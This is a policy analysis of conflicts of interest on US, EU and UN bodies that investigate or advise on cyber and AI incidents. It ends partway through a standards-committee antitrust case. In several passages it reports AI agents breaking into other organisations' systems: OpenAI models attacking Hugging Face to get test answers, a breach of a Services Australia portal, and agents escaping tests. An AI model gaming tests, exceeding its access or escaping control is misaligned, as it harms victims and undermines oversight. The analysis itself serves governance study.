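The board's fourth and last review concerned Salt Typhoon, the Chinese hacking group behind the telecoms intrusions. In January 2025, immediately after President Trump's inauguration, the department dismissed all members of the board and of its other advisory committees. The department said in a statement quoted by TechTarget that it would not tolerate committees that undermined its security mission, "the President's agenda or Constitutional rights of Americans".

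One dismissed member said the review was still at an early stage, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). Moussouris, who had left the board the previous spring, expected that any new members would have to start again. Trump kept the executive order that created the board, but by September 2025 the administration had appointed nobody to it, Greene reported. The charter was due to expire that month unless the department renewed it.

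No disclosure or recusal rule could have prevented the dismissals, because such rules limit what companies can gain from a member and do not protect members from removal by the government. The charter gave private members two-year terms but let the secretary of homeland security close the board at any time, which would end every appointment. Full-time investigators with no industry ties would have been just as easy to dismiss.

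Full-time members would also have had more to lose from being removed, because they would have lost their jobs, whereas a Google executive who loses an unpaid seat still has a salary. Replacing industry members with full-time ones could therefore make a board less dependent on companies but more cautious about criticising the government, unless the law also protected its members from removal.

The draft bill would have solved only part of this problem. It would have established the board in law, so a president could not have abolished it by cancelling an executive order. But the secretary would still have chosen the members, and the bill did not limit the secretary's power to dismiss them.

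## Proposed United States boards for AI incidents and risks

When AI agents began breaking into other organisations' computers in 2026, the companies that ran the agents did most of the investigating. Senator Edward Markey and two members of the House of Representatives have since proposed federal boards to investigate such incidents. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a board that would instead write testing methods and best practices for the whole industry, and some of its members would work for AI developers.

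### The developer's own review

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing. The models were trying to get the answers to the test, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI 'kill switch' bill*. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and promised to keep reviewing it with Hugging Face and to share the findings. OpenAI also let in reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI.

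Those reviewers depended on OpenAI's permission. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reports that developers control the scope, terms and time frames when they give such organisations access. Scope is probably the most important of these. A developer can let reviewers examine how its agents escaped from a test, but not whether managers had ignored a warning. The terms may restrict which records the reviewers can quote, and a short deadline may stop them from rerunning the test. The reviewers' report could then be accurate but cover only the part of the incident that the developer let them examine.

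Even unpaid reviewers have a reason to go easy on a developer, because they need its permission to see the next incident and it could refuse after a harsh report. Investment arbitrators who hope for another appointment are in much the same position.

Hugging Face's involvement was some protection, because a company that has suffered a break-in has its own logs and good reason to contradict the intruder. But both sides can also share an interest in withholding facts that their customers would want to know, since the victim may not want to reveal how weak its defences were, nor the intruder how poorly it contained its agents.

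The developer can also decide when anyone else hears about an incident. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the Australian government's social services agency. The breach happened in June and OpenAI learned of it in August. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it wrote to a general government inbox. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to work out what had happened. An outside board with strong powers might not have acted sooner, since it can't investigate an incident nobody has reported to it.

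### Chief executives as advisers

The government had already given developers seats on an AI board. In 2024, on President Biden's instructions, the Department of Homeland Security set up a 22-member Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. Intelligence Community News' *DHS stands up AI safety and security board* lists Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a member. Other members came from hardware companies, infrastructure operators, public office, civil rights groups and universities. The board was to recommend how pipeline and power grid operators, transport firms and internet providers could use AI responsibly and prepare for disruptions it might cause.

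This board gave general advice and did not judge anyone's conduct, so having a developer's chief executive as a member was less of a problem than it would be on an incident review. Klappholz's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* quotes the security researcher Joseph Thacker, who saw a large conflict of interest in seating companies that build closed models, which outsiders cannot download and modify. Those companies had a commercial incentive to recommend against open models "for 'safety reasons'". Such a bias would be hard to detect, because people with nothing to gain also make safety arguments against open models.

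Recusal could not have solved Thacker's problem. A recommendation against open models would have helped every closed developer on the board, so all of them would have had to withdraw from one of its most important questions. Adding developers of open models would have been a better remedy, because the board's work was more like bargaining than judging. The board presumably lost its members in January 2025, when the department dismissed everyone on its advisory committees.

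### Two boards that would investigate incidents

Markey introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026. The president would appoint the board's five members to five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three could belong to one party, a design close to the NTSB's. The board would investigate attacks by AI agents on federal systems or critical infrastructure, "near misses", weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight. It could subpoena witnesses, and its staff would include engineers, malware analysts and forensic specialists. ExecutiveGov, a news site that covers federal agencies, adds that the board would publish its findings and run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. The board would not assign legal fault.

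Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, which also housed the Cyber Safety Review Board. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the bill contains rules on membership, conflicts of interest and access to information. An investigation could begin only if a majority of the board voted for it. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* mentions published criteria for selecting cases and regular oversight by Congress.

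Warner's U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), was introduced in July. It would place an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency.

| | Markey | ROOT CAUSE Act | Warner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Independent, coordinating with the commerce secretary | CISA | NIST |
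| Main work | Investigating incidents and near misses | Investigating major incidents | Writing evaluation methods and best practices |
| Conflict rules | Federal ethics law, as for other presidential appointees | Rules in the bill | A policy that the board writes itself |
| Evidence | Subpoenas | Access rules in the bill | Threat briefings from intelligence agencies |
| Power over companies | No findings of legal fault | No regulation, enforcement or findings of liability | Advice, though it could affect which models the law covers |

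Markey's design reduces the need for developers on the board. The board could compel a developer's engineers to testify and hire people able to check their answers, which weakens the usual argument for seating developers, that only they understand the systems. Companies would also have less reason to see the board's subpoenas as an attack by competitors, which was Tarah Wheeler's worry about the Cyber Safety Review Board.

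The likely conflicts depend on whether board members keep their other jobs. The NTSB's members serve full-time, as DFRLab points out. If the members of Markey's board do too, nobody could sit on it while drawing a developer's salary, and the main worry would be past employment. The federal impartiality rule that also covers FDA advisers generally treats a former employer as a possible conflict for one year. An engineer who left a developer to join the board could therefore vote on that developer's accidents for most of a five-year term, even if the engineer still had friends there or hoped to go back.

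Markey's board would also have to coordinate with the commerce secretary, whose department includes NIST. Since the board would investigate gaps in federal oversight, it might sometimes have to criticise that department.

The ROOT CAUSE Act has a similar weakness, because the new board, like the old one, might have to examine CISA's own failures. Letting the board choose its cases by vote, under published criteria, partly addresses this problem. But companies might still hesitate to confide in CISA, which is why Jeff Greene wanted the old board's staff moved out of the agency.

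The vote to open an investigation also needs its own recusal rule. A developer's employee who helps block an inquiry into the company protects it more than one who softens a report, and leaves no report for anyone to criticise. The effect of recusal also depends on how the board counts a majority. A 15-member board, the size of the Cyber Safety Review Board, would have eight voting members left if seven had to withdraw because of ties to the industry. If opening a case took a majority of those voting, five votes would be enough. If it took a majority of all seats, all eight members would have to agree, so each recusal would have the same effect as a vote against investigating.

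On the same day, House Republicans introduced a companion bill, the BRIDGE AI Act, under which CISA would recruit AI specialists from private companies, universities and national laboratories. Some of them might work for the new board. A specialist who came from a developer and planned to return would need the same checks as a board member, because staff draft the findings and decide which logs to examine.

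All three bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless they pass first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, by at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. That probably helps Markey's and Warner's proposals more than the ROOT CAUSE Act, which comes from House Republicans but has a Democratic co-sponsor. Lau and colleagues also report that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a select panel on AI because they want to protect their own jurisdictions. The same rivalry could affect the choice between a board in CISA and one tied to the Commerce Department. Congress might instead prefer the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits of large developers (*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, Washington Examiner).

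### Who would sit on Warner's board

Under Warner's bill the commerce and treasury secretaries and the directors of NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) would each choose at least one member. The commerce secretary would then add outside experts from four categories:

- leading technical experts who are not affiliated with a developer or provider of AI systems
- leading technical experts who are affiliated with one
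- people who know how to develop evaluations for AI models
- people with other knowledge that the secretary considers useful.

If a member leaves early, the chair must try to nominate a replacement from the same "stakeholder category", which suggests that Warner meant each category to have a seat. A secretary who wanted no developers on the board might still argue that choosing "from among" people in these categories does not mean choosing some from each.

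The bill does not cap the number of members in any category, so the secretary could appoint one affiliated expert or ten. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which would govern the board's procedures under the bill, calls for a fair balance of viewpoints on advisory committees but sets no numbers. The bill also does not define "affiliated". A professor who owns shares in a developer but does not work there is arguably unaffiliated and could take a seat meant for an independent expert. An evaluator who earns most of their income from one developer could take a seat in the evaluation category.

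Members would elect the chair, and nothing in Warner's bill prevents them from choosing a developer's employee. On the Cyber Safety Review Board, the chair had to be an official. Under the bill, the chair would approve any subgroups and, in consultation with a federal officer, meeting agendas. The conflict clause covers only deliberations and votes, so it would not stop a chair who works for a developer from leaving an awkward subject off the agenda.

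The members' role is also ambiguous. They would owe a "fiduciary responsibility to the Board", which sounds like the duty of a special government employee, but the phrase "stakeholder category" suggests that they would be representatives. GAO criticised the same confusion in 2004. Section 208 would apply to Warner's outside experts, in addition to the board's own policy, if the commerce secretary appointed them as special government employees, but not if the secretary appointed them as representatives.

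Warner's proposal would require every board member to publicly disclose all relevant financial and employment relationships. This is a stronger rule than the Cyber Safety Review Board's, whose members filed confidential forms. Anyone who broke the conflict policy would lose their seat. But the board would write and enforce that policy itself, so members who work for developers would help decide when such members must withdraw. At the Cyber Safety Review Board, career ethics lawyers made those decisions.

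### What counts as a direct benefit

The policy must stop members from joining deliberations or votes from which they or their employer "would directly and materially benefit". This rule would be less clear for Warner's board than for a panel that awarded contracts or ruled on complaints, because nearly all of the board's work would apply to every developer. The board would develop a way to decide which capabilities pose a serious risk, and recommend best practices on cybersecurity, the risks posed by developers' own staff, the documents published with each model and the resources developers should put into safety research.

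Suppose the board is voting on whether to recommend a costly security measure. A developer that lacks it saves money if the proposal fails, while one that already has it gains if the proposal passes, because its rivals must spend money to catch up. Almost any recommendation would leave each developer better or worse off than the alternative. If that counts as a direct and material benefit, the affiliated experts must withdraw from nearly all of the board's substantive work, and the seats the bill creates for them would serve almost no purpose. Lawyers generally avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless.

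But a lawyer could also say that a benefit is direct only if the vote itself delivers it, as when a committee awards someone a grant. A developer would gain from the board's recommendations only after NIST or the developer's rivals or customers had reacted to them. On this reading, a developer's employee could take part in nearly all of the board's work. The clause would still apply if the board proposed to adopt a testing product that a member's employer sells. It might also apply when the board meets in closed session to discuss a company's proprietary information, because a rival's employee would gain by listening.

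Another problem is that Warner's clause refers only to a "benefit", whereas Section 208 applies whether a decision would help or harm a member's financial interests. A member whose employer would lose a lot of money under a proposal has a strong reason to vote against it. Avoiding that loss could count as a benefit, but then whether the member had to withdraw would depend on the result of the vote, which nobody knows beforehand.

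The bill defines a frontier model as one that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk. The board's most consequential task is to develop a way to decide what counts as a high level, and NIST would probably rely on its answer. Providers would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), at least 21 days before release. A provider that did not would have seven days to correct the violation before facing a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

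If a developer's next model performs close to the proposed threshold, the developer's employee on the board could help decide whether the company must hand the model over. Although the question is general in form, the broad reading would exclude this employee, while the narrow one probably would not.

A better test would be whether the matter has a "special or distinct effect" on the member's employer, as in the exemption for matters of general applicability that covers FDA advisers. A standard format for model documentation would affect all developers in much the same way, so their employees could vote on it. A capability threshold that applied only to one company's forthcoming model would affect that company distinctly, so its employee would have to withdraw. The exemption would not cover employees who own shares in their company, though, and developers often pay their staff partly in shares.

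### An incident at developer A

Suppose developer A's agents escape from a test and damage a hospital network, and five experts are candidates for the board that will handle the incident. One is an engineer at A, and another works for A's rival, B. The others are an employee of a cloud computing company that has invested in A, an evaluator whom A pays to test its models, and a professor who owns shares in A.

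If all five sat on an investigating board and kept their jobs and investments, section 208 would disqualify most of them. A's engineer works for a company with an obvious stake in the findings. The cloud company owns part of A, so its employee has much the same problem, and the professor has a personal stake. The evaluator would probably have to withdraw too, because the investigation might find the earlier tests inadequate and A might cancel the contract. It is unclear whether section 208 would disqualify B's engineer, as it would have been for a Google employee in a review of Microsoft.

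At most one of the five members would be left, so the board could not act if a quorum is three, a simple majority of Markey's five seats. If the professor sold the shares in A, two members could sit, and a waiver for the evaluator would make three. Those three would be A's rival, the professor who used to own shares in A, and the evaluator who works for A as a contractor.

The result improves if the posts are full-time and all five members give up their jobs and sell their shares. In the first year, the impartiality rule would still generally keep A's former engineer out of the case, and would also exclude the evaluator if A had paid them personally. The remaining three would be exactly a quorum. After a year, all five could take part. No president is likely to choose five people with these ties, but a five-member board loses its quorum whenever three members are recused.

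The ROOT CAUSE board would get similar results if its conflict rules followed section 208, as the department's 2023 draft bill for the Cyber Safety Review Board did. It would face the problem earlier because it needs a majority to open the case. If the rules named competitors explicitly, as the old board's charter did, B's engineer would also have to withdraw, and none of the five could vote.

Under Warner's bill, none of the five would judge the incident. The hospital, A or an outside researcher could voluntarily report it to NIST, whose director would identify its causes and decide whether it belonged in a public database. The director would have to consult the system's developer or provider before publishing anything about a safety incident, but the hospital would have no equivalent right. Consulting A could help NIST correct errors, but A would be discussing the causes with the person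 who decides them, and nobody would be there to challenge its account. The NTSB handles this better by putting the parties' written submissions in a public file.

The incident would reach Warner's board later, perhaps through a proposed best practice that developers test agents only on computers with no internet connection. All five candidates could have seats by then. The engineers from A and B would count as affiliated experts, and so would the cloud company's employee if that company provides AI systems. The evaluator would fill the evaluation category, and the professor could sit as an unaffiliated expert. The next table compares how the five candidates would fare.

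| Candidate | Investigating A, under section 208 | Voting on the new practice, "benefit" read broadly | Voting on the new practice, "benefit" read narrowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer at A | Out | Out | In |
| Engineer at B | Doubtful | Out | In |
| Employee of A's cloud investor | Out | Out | In |
| Evaluator whom A pays | Probably out | Out | In |
| Professor with A's shares | Out | Out | In |
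| Number left | 0 or 1 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose the board has ten members, including one government employee chosen by each of the five appointing officials. Warner leaves the quorum to the board's bylaws, which the members would have to write within 120 days of the law's enactment. If they chose a simple majority, a quorum would be six. On the broad reading, only the five government employees could vote, one short of a quorum, so the board could not adopt the practice. The bylaws could avoid this by counting only members eligible to vote, which would lower the quorum to three. But because decisions need only a majority of those present and voting, two people could then decide a recommendation for the entire industry.

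On the narrow reading, all ten members vote, so the five candidates have half the votes and could block any proposal by voting together. If one of the government employees were absent, they could also pass a proposal by five votes to four. Four of the five have a financial interest in A, but the public might not notice this because only three people count as affiliated with a developer under the categories they fill.

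The "special or distinct effect" test would let most of them vote on this practice, because the practice would apply to every developer that tests agents. The evaluator might have to withdraw if it would bring extra work to testing firms. That is reasonable for each member individually, but people with a stake in A could still hold up to four of the ten votes. No recusal clause can fix that, because the problem is the mix of members. Warner could fix it by capping the seats for people with financial ties to developers, and by counting shares, investments and testing contracts as ties.

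## The scientific panels of the European Union and the United Nations

The AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI across the European Union, puts independent experts and developers' employees on separate bodies, whereas Warner's bill would put them on the same board. The 60 experts on the Act's Scientific Panel help to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and must be independent of every AI provider. The Act's Advisory Forum seats companies alongside campaigners and academics. The United Nations also has a scientific panel, with 40 members and much less disclosure.

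### From an alert to an investigation

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Scientific Panel helps the Office develop tests and classify models, and can send it a "qualified alert" about a particular model. To send an alert, the panel needs reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. A model is presumed to meet those conditions if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetical operations.

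An alert must identify the provider and give facts and reasons. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs the panel, requires a simple majority of members to approve an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to process it. The office can close the matter, demand documents, evaluate the model or ask the provider to take measures. The European Commission may also classify the model as a systemic risk, and the provider must then assess and reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements.

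Issuing alerts brings the panel close to adjudication, although an alert is more like a prosecutor's decision to bring a charge than a verdict. Members conclude from evidence that one company's product may be dangerous, and the company may face costly duties as a result. The Regulation does not require the panel to hear from the company first. If developers' employees could sit on the panel, one might help start an investigation of a rival or prevent one of their own employer.

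The panel has already contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published in November 2026. The requests concerned recent incidents in which the companies had lost control of their models. A member who wanted to protect either company could have done so by not suggesting an awkward question.

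Recusals could make alerts harder to issue, just as they could make investigations harder to open under the ROOT CAUSE Act. If an alert requires a majority of all 60 members, it needs 31 votes, however many members have withdrawn. The panel's rules of procedure must also cover voting by "silence procedure", in which a proposal usually passes unless members object. A recused member's silence should not count as consent.

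### The tie that "could affect their independence"

*Article 68* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires members of the EU's scientific panel to have "independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models". Members may not take instructions from anyone and must publicly declare their interests. The AI Office must "actively manage and prevent potential conflicts of interest".

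Under Article 10 of the Regulation, members serve in a personal capacity and cannot delegate their work. They must declare any interest that people might reasonably think compromises their independence, including relevant interests of close family. During the two-year term, a member must be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity".

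Without that final qualifier, the rule would be far too broad. Anyone who pays for a chatbot has a contract with a provider. The Act also counts as a provider any organisation that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, even free of charge. A university that builds a chatbot for its students could therefore be a provider, and its professors would be a provider's employees. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) omitted the qualifier. Read literally, it would have excluded many of the academics the Commission wanted to recruit.

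"Could" is a low threshold, so the ban should nearly always cover a paid consultancy for a large developer. The qualifier can exempt some jobs and contracts, but it doesn't extend the ban to other ties, such as shares. The next table applies Article 10's ban, and the declaration form attached to the call, to ties an AI expert might have.

| Tie | Does the ban cover it? | Must the expert declare it? |
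|---|---|---|
| Current job at an AI developer | Yes | Yes |
| Personal consultancy for a developer | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Job at a testing firm that a developer pays | Probably not, because the firm holds the contract | Yes |
| Shares in a developer | Not expressly | Yes, if worth over €10,000 or carrying at least 5% of votes |
| Developer's grant to the expert's university | Probably not, because the university holds the contract | Yes, for the past five years |
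| Past job at a developer | No | Yes, for the past five years |

The ban has no cooling-off period. An engineer could leave a developer the day before applying and keep a large shareholding without having a forbidden job or contract. In the United States, section 208 would cover the shares, and the federal impartiality rule would cover the recent job.

Whether the AI Office can exclude this engineer depends on how it reads Article 10. The article says that members must be independent of providers, "requiring that" they have no such job or contract. If independence means only that, owning a million euros of shares in a developer would not breach it. The better reading is that the article sets a minimum, and the Office can decide that the shares make the engineer unsuitable, because an implementing regulation cannot weaken the Act, and Article 68 does not limit independence to jobs and contracts.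 The declarations would also have little purpose if the Office could not act on them.

Officials therefore have a lot of discretion. Under the guidance attached to the call, a declared interest does not automatically disqualify an applicant. If officials find a conflict, they can refuse to appoint the expert or exclude them from certain meetings, drafting work or votes. A professor whose university takes money from one developer could join the panel and recuse themselves when that developer's models came up. Recusal is more practical on a panel of 60 than on a five-member board.

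### Who checks the experts

The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, jointly run the panel's secretariat, which identifies and manages conflicts. The Office can dismiss a member who breaks the rules. This is safer than Warner's bill, under which board members would enforce their own policy.

But the AI Office also has an interest in what the panel does. An alert about a model that the Office had already examined and found acceptable would embarrass the Office, so members who hope for another term may be reluctant to issue such an alert. The public might never hear about an alert either. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, asked in its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) that the Office publish a summary of its decision after each alert. The final Regulation does not require this, and its list of documents for publication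 does not mention alerts by name.

One person may both sit on the panel and advise the AI Office. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported in July 2026 that the Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its Lead Scientific Adviser. The European Commission's list of panel members, last updated in November, includes the same name. An adviser who also votes on alerts could end up advising the Office on how to respond to them. The provider ban does not cover ties to the Office, but abstaining from votes on alerts would solve most of the problem.

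### Whether to manage conflicts or exclude them

The Commission published a draft of the Regulation for comment in October 2024. According to a summary by LexisNexis, a legal publisher, the draft required appointees to have no conflicts of interest, while the final version required only that they be independent from providers. Bertuzzi (2025) also described the changes on conflicts as significant in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts*. In effect, the Commission replaced automatic exclusion with case-by-case judgment for all conflicts except jobs and contracts. It also made alerts easier to issue. The draft had required a qualified majority, which the Future of Life Institute called an unnecessarily high bar for a step that does not automatically lead to a finding against the model.

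The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, had wanted a stricter approach. Its letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to gain indirect influence over regulators, and that the Commission therefore could not "actively manage" conflicts and would have to exclude them. The letter quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who wrote that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) repeated that the panel should avoid any appearance of a conflict.

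ICCL's best practical argument is that providers would successfully challenge decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial. It cited a pharmaceuticals case from March 2024. A developer facing expensive obligations would have good reason to search the members' declarations for ties to its competitors. The AI Office takes the final decision, which may make such a challenge harder, but the Office would still have to defend its reliance on an alert from members with conflicts of interest.

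The demand for total exclusion is harder to defend. Under the Act, the AI Office is to manage conflicts as well as prevent them, and a ban on every appearance of conflict is open to Thompson's objection that it invites accusations from people who know little about the facts. The letter also quotes a US antitrust official who found truly neutral academic experts "increasingly rare", yet says the Commission will easily find enough of them. ICCL explained that European governments fund the best academics. If there were too few, it suggested, the Commission could consider experts with conflicts for the Advisory Forum instead.

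Others thought a strict rule would exclude too many experts. Kai Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, wrote in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that the best people in AI often have some contact with industry, through research grants, policy work or contracts to test models for weaknesses. He thought this was acceptable if a decent number of members had no such ties and the panel was impartial as a group. The Future of Life Institute likewise considered expertise on AI risks scarce worldwide.

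The Commission received hundreds of applications for the 60 seats, but perhaps few of the applicants knew the most advanced models well. National quotas narrowed the choice further. Each country in the EU or the wider European Economic Area was to have between one and three members if it had suitable applicants, and at least 48 seats had to go to nationals of these countries.

Zenner's idea of impartiality as a group works better for a vote of the whole panel than for the work before it. For each task, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. Only these three can see confidential documents that the Commission obtains from a provider at the panel's request. If the rapporteur has a tie to that provider, the other 57 members, even if impartial, cannot easily check what the rapporteur left out. The Commission could apply something close to ICCL's standard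 to these three and a looser one to everyone else. The Regulation already requires the Commission to consider possible conflicts when it appoints them.

### The appointments of June 2026

The Commission appointed both bodies on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Bertuzzi had reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (2025) that officials planned to rely on the panel's alerts for the year before their full powers began in August 2026, but the panel existed for only the last two months of that year.

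Most of the 60 experts work in academia, and the rest come from independent research, civil society and organisations linked to the public sector. Eleven are nationals of countries outside the European Economic Area, one fewer than the maximum. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. The Commission publishes the members' declarations of interest with their biographies, so developers and journalists can check them, which they could not do for the Cyber Safety Review Board.

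The Commission has been less open about another adviser. In June it appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, chair of the supervisory board of the industrial company Siemens, as its special representative for AI. Bluewin's *New EU AI advisor* reports that members of the European Parliament objected because Siemens had lobbied to exempt industry from the Act's stricter rules. A Commission spokesperson said precautions would prevent a conflict but declined to describe them, citing data protection.

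The ban on ties to providers does not cover organisations that campaign about AI. One member of the Scientific Panel, Mantas Mazeika, works for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and advocacy on AI risks, according to CAIS's *Research Scientist Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026). Moës and another member, Adam Gleave, run non-profits. El Cronista's *UN: AI experts demand independent inspections* reports that in September both attributed the absence of a major AI catastrophe so far either to luck or to the models' narrow objectives. The panel later helped write the questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about loss of control.

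None of this breaks Article 10, and people who study a danger professionally usually have opinions about it. But a developer could reasonably ask whether a panel member has prejudged its case. Applicants must declare any position in which they represented interests or defended an opinion in the panel's field, so the AI Office has the information to decide when a member should step aside.

### Who speaks in the Advisory Forum

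Article 67 of the Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Advisory Forum's membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, among businesses, smaller and larger firms. The European Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applicants. Two EU agencies and three European standards organisations also have permanent seats.

The rule sets no numbers, and critics soon questioned the balance. *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), by ECNL, a non-profit law organisation with a staff member on the Forum, counted 36 members from organisations registered as non-profits, about a fifth of the total. That count does not prove that commercial interests dominate, because academics may also count as non-commercial. But trade associations often register as non-profits too, so the share of members who speak for the public could be below a fifth.

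In November the Forum elected two co-chairs, one for commercial and one for non-commercial views, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The commercial co-chair is an executive at a Portuguese company that sells an AI analytics platform. Her job would disqualify her from the Scientific Panel, but on the Forum she openly represents commercial views. The Forum only gives advice, so a business majority could not impose anything on the other members. But it could present its own position to the Commission as the view of the whole Forum unless the Forum's opinions also record dissent.

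### The United Nations panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the state of the science for governments and does not enforce rules against companies. The General Assembly created it by resolution, the Secretary-General shortlisted candidates, and member states appointed 40 of them to serve in a personal capacity. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026.

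Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that the report names the panel's funders but gives no amounts or conditions. The funders are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. The report also contains no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues say these omissions leave readers unable to rule out improper influence, but are not evidence of it. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from opponents of the idea.

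Tucker and colleagues describe three ways in which international bodies handle declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable public database of members' forms. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. Members of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) disclose their interests in confidence to a standing committee. Tucker and colleagues prefer public, itemised declarations and a committee that can require recusal.

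Two of their other criticisms concern influence that a financial disclosure form would miss. The first is that the report gives most attention to advanced AI and catastrophic risk, which are also the research interests of some prominent members. The second is that it relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, even though it warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. Excluding developers' employees does not make a panel independent if developers produce most of the data.

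In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in the Byline Times article *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. Ties through a donor are hard to assess, because a philanthropist who has backed both a developer and a scientist's research may want that developer to prosper, or may mainly want AI to be safe. The EU's ban would not cover such ties either, because a donor is not normally a provider. But applicants to the EU panel must declare research support from any body with an interest in the field, including non-profits, and the Commission publishes their answers.

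The UN panel writes about the whole field, so a company has less to lose from its report than from an EU alert. This weakens the case for excluding members with ties to developers, but readers need to know about those ties just as much. Members could also stay on the panel and withdraw only from work on the passages that most affect their funders.

States are a second source of pressure, since they appoint the members. The panel's secretariat is also part of a UN office that has its own policies to promote. Tucker and colleagues want pooled funding, so that no government pays for a particular piece of work, and a clear separation between the scientists and the secretariat.

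### The Oxford proposal

In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, written before the UN settled the panel's design, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) tried to combine scientific rigour with political legitimacy. They started from a UN draft of March 2025, under which experts would fully disclose any "financial, professional, and personal interests that may affect impartiality or independence". They proposed a stricter rule that would keep people with current ties off the main scientific body.

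That body would be a committee of 15 to 20 experts who did not work for industry or government or earn significant consulting fees from them. Four working groups of similar size would prepare reports on particular topics, and each group could include up to three experts with industry ties. Companies and civil society would each have an advisory council, which could comment on drafts and, if all its members agreed, add footnotes to the main report.

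The cap is the most useful part of the proposal for AI panels. Three members in a group of 15 could explain how developers work but would be far too few to outvote the others. The independent committee would also have to approve each group's report by a two-thirds majority. However, Morse and colleagues do not propose a cooling-off period, so former employees could join the committee at once, as under Article 10.

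To gain political support, they would also give 40 elected member states the power to approve the main report. A state that disagreed could add a footnote, and two-thirds of the states (27) could change the text. The footnotes would do little harm, since readers could see who objected and what the scientists had written. The power to amend is riskier, because governments could use it to rewrite a finding that their own AI companies disliked.

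## Private standards committees and competition law

The EU keeps developers' employees off its Scientific Panel, but private committees that write technical standards deliberately include companies with a stake in the outcome. These companies know how the products work and what a new requirement would cost. A voluntary standard also achieves little unless companies adopt it, and they are more likely to do so if they helped write it. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) argues that taking part is ethical and a service to society if the committee balances the interested parties, members disclose their interests and everyone acts in good faith.

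Private standards committees raise concerns under competition law because competitors who agree on a standard also agree, in effect, not to make or buy certain products. American courts allow such agreements because a good safety standard can help buyers and even increase competition. But the committee's procedures have to stop members from using the standard to shut out a rival, which they failed to do in two cases from the 1980s.

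### An official answer about a rival's product

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published more than 400 engineering codes, and volunteers from industry and government did much of the work. The codes were advisory, but 46 states had adopted the one for boilers. It required heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low, because a boiler that runs dry can explode.

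McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. A newcomer, Hydrolevel, sold one with a short time delay, so bubbling water would not shut off the boiler needlessly. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller.

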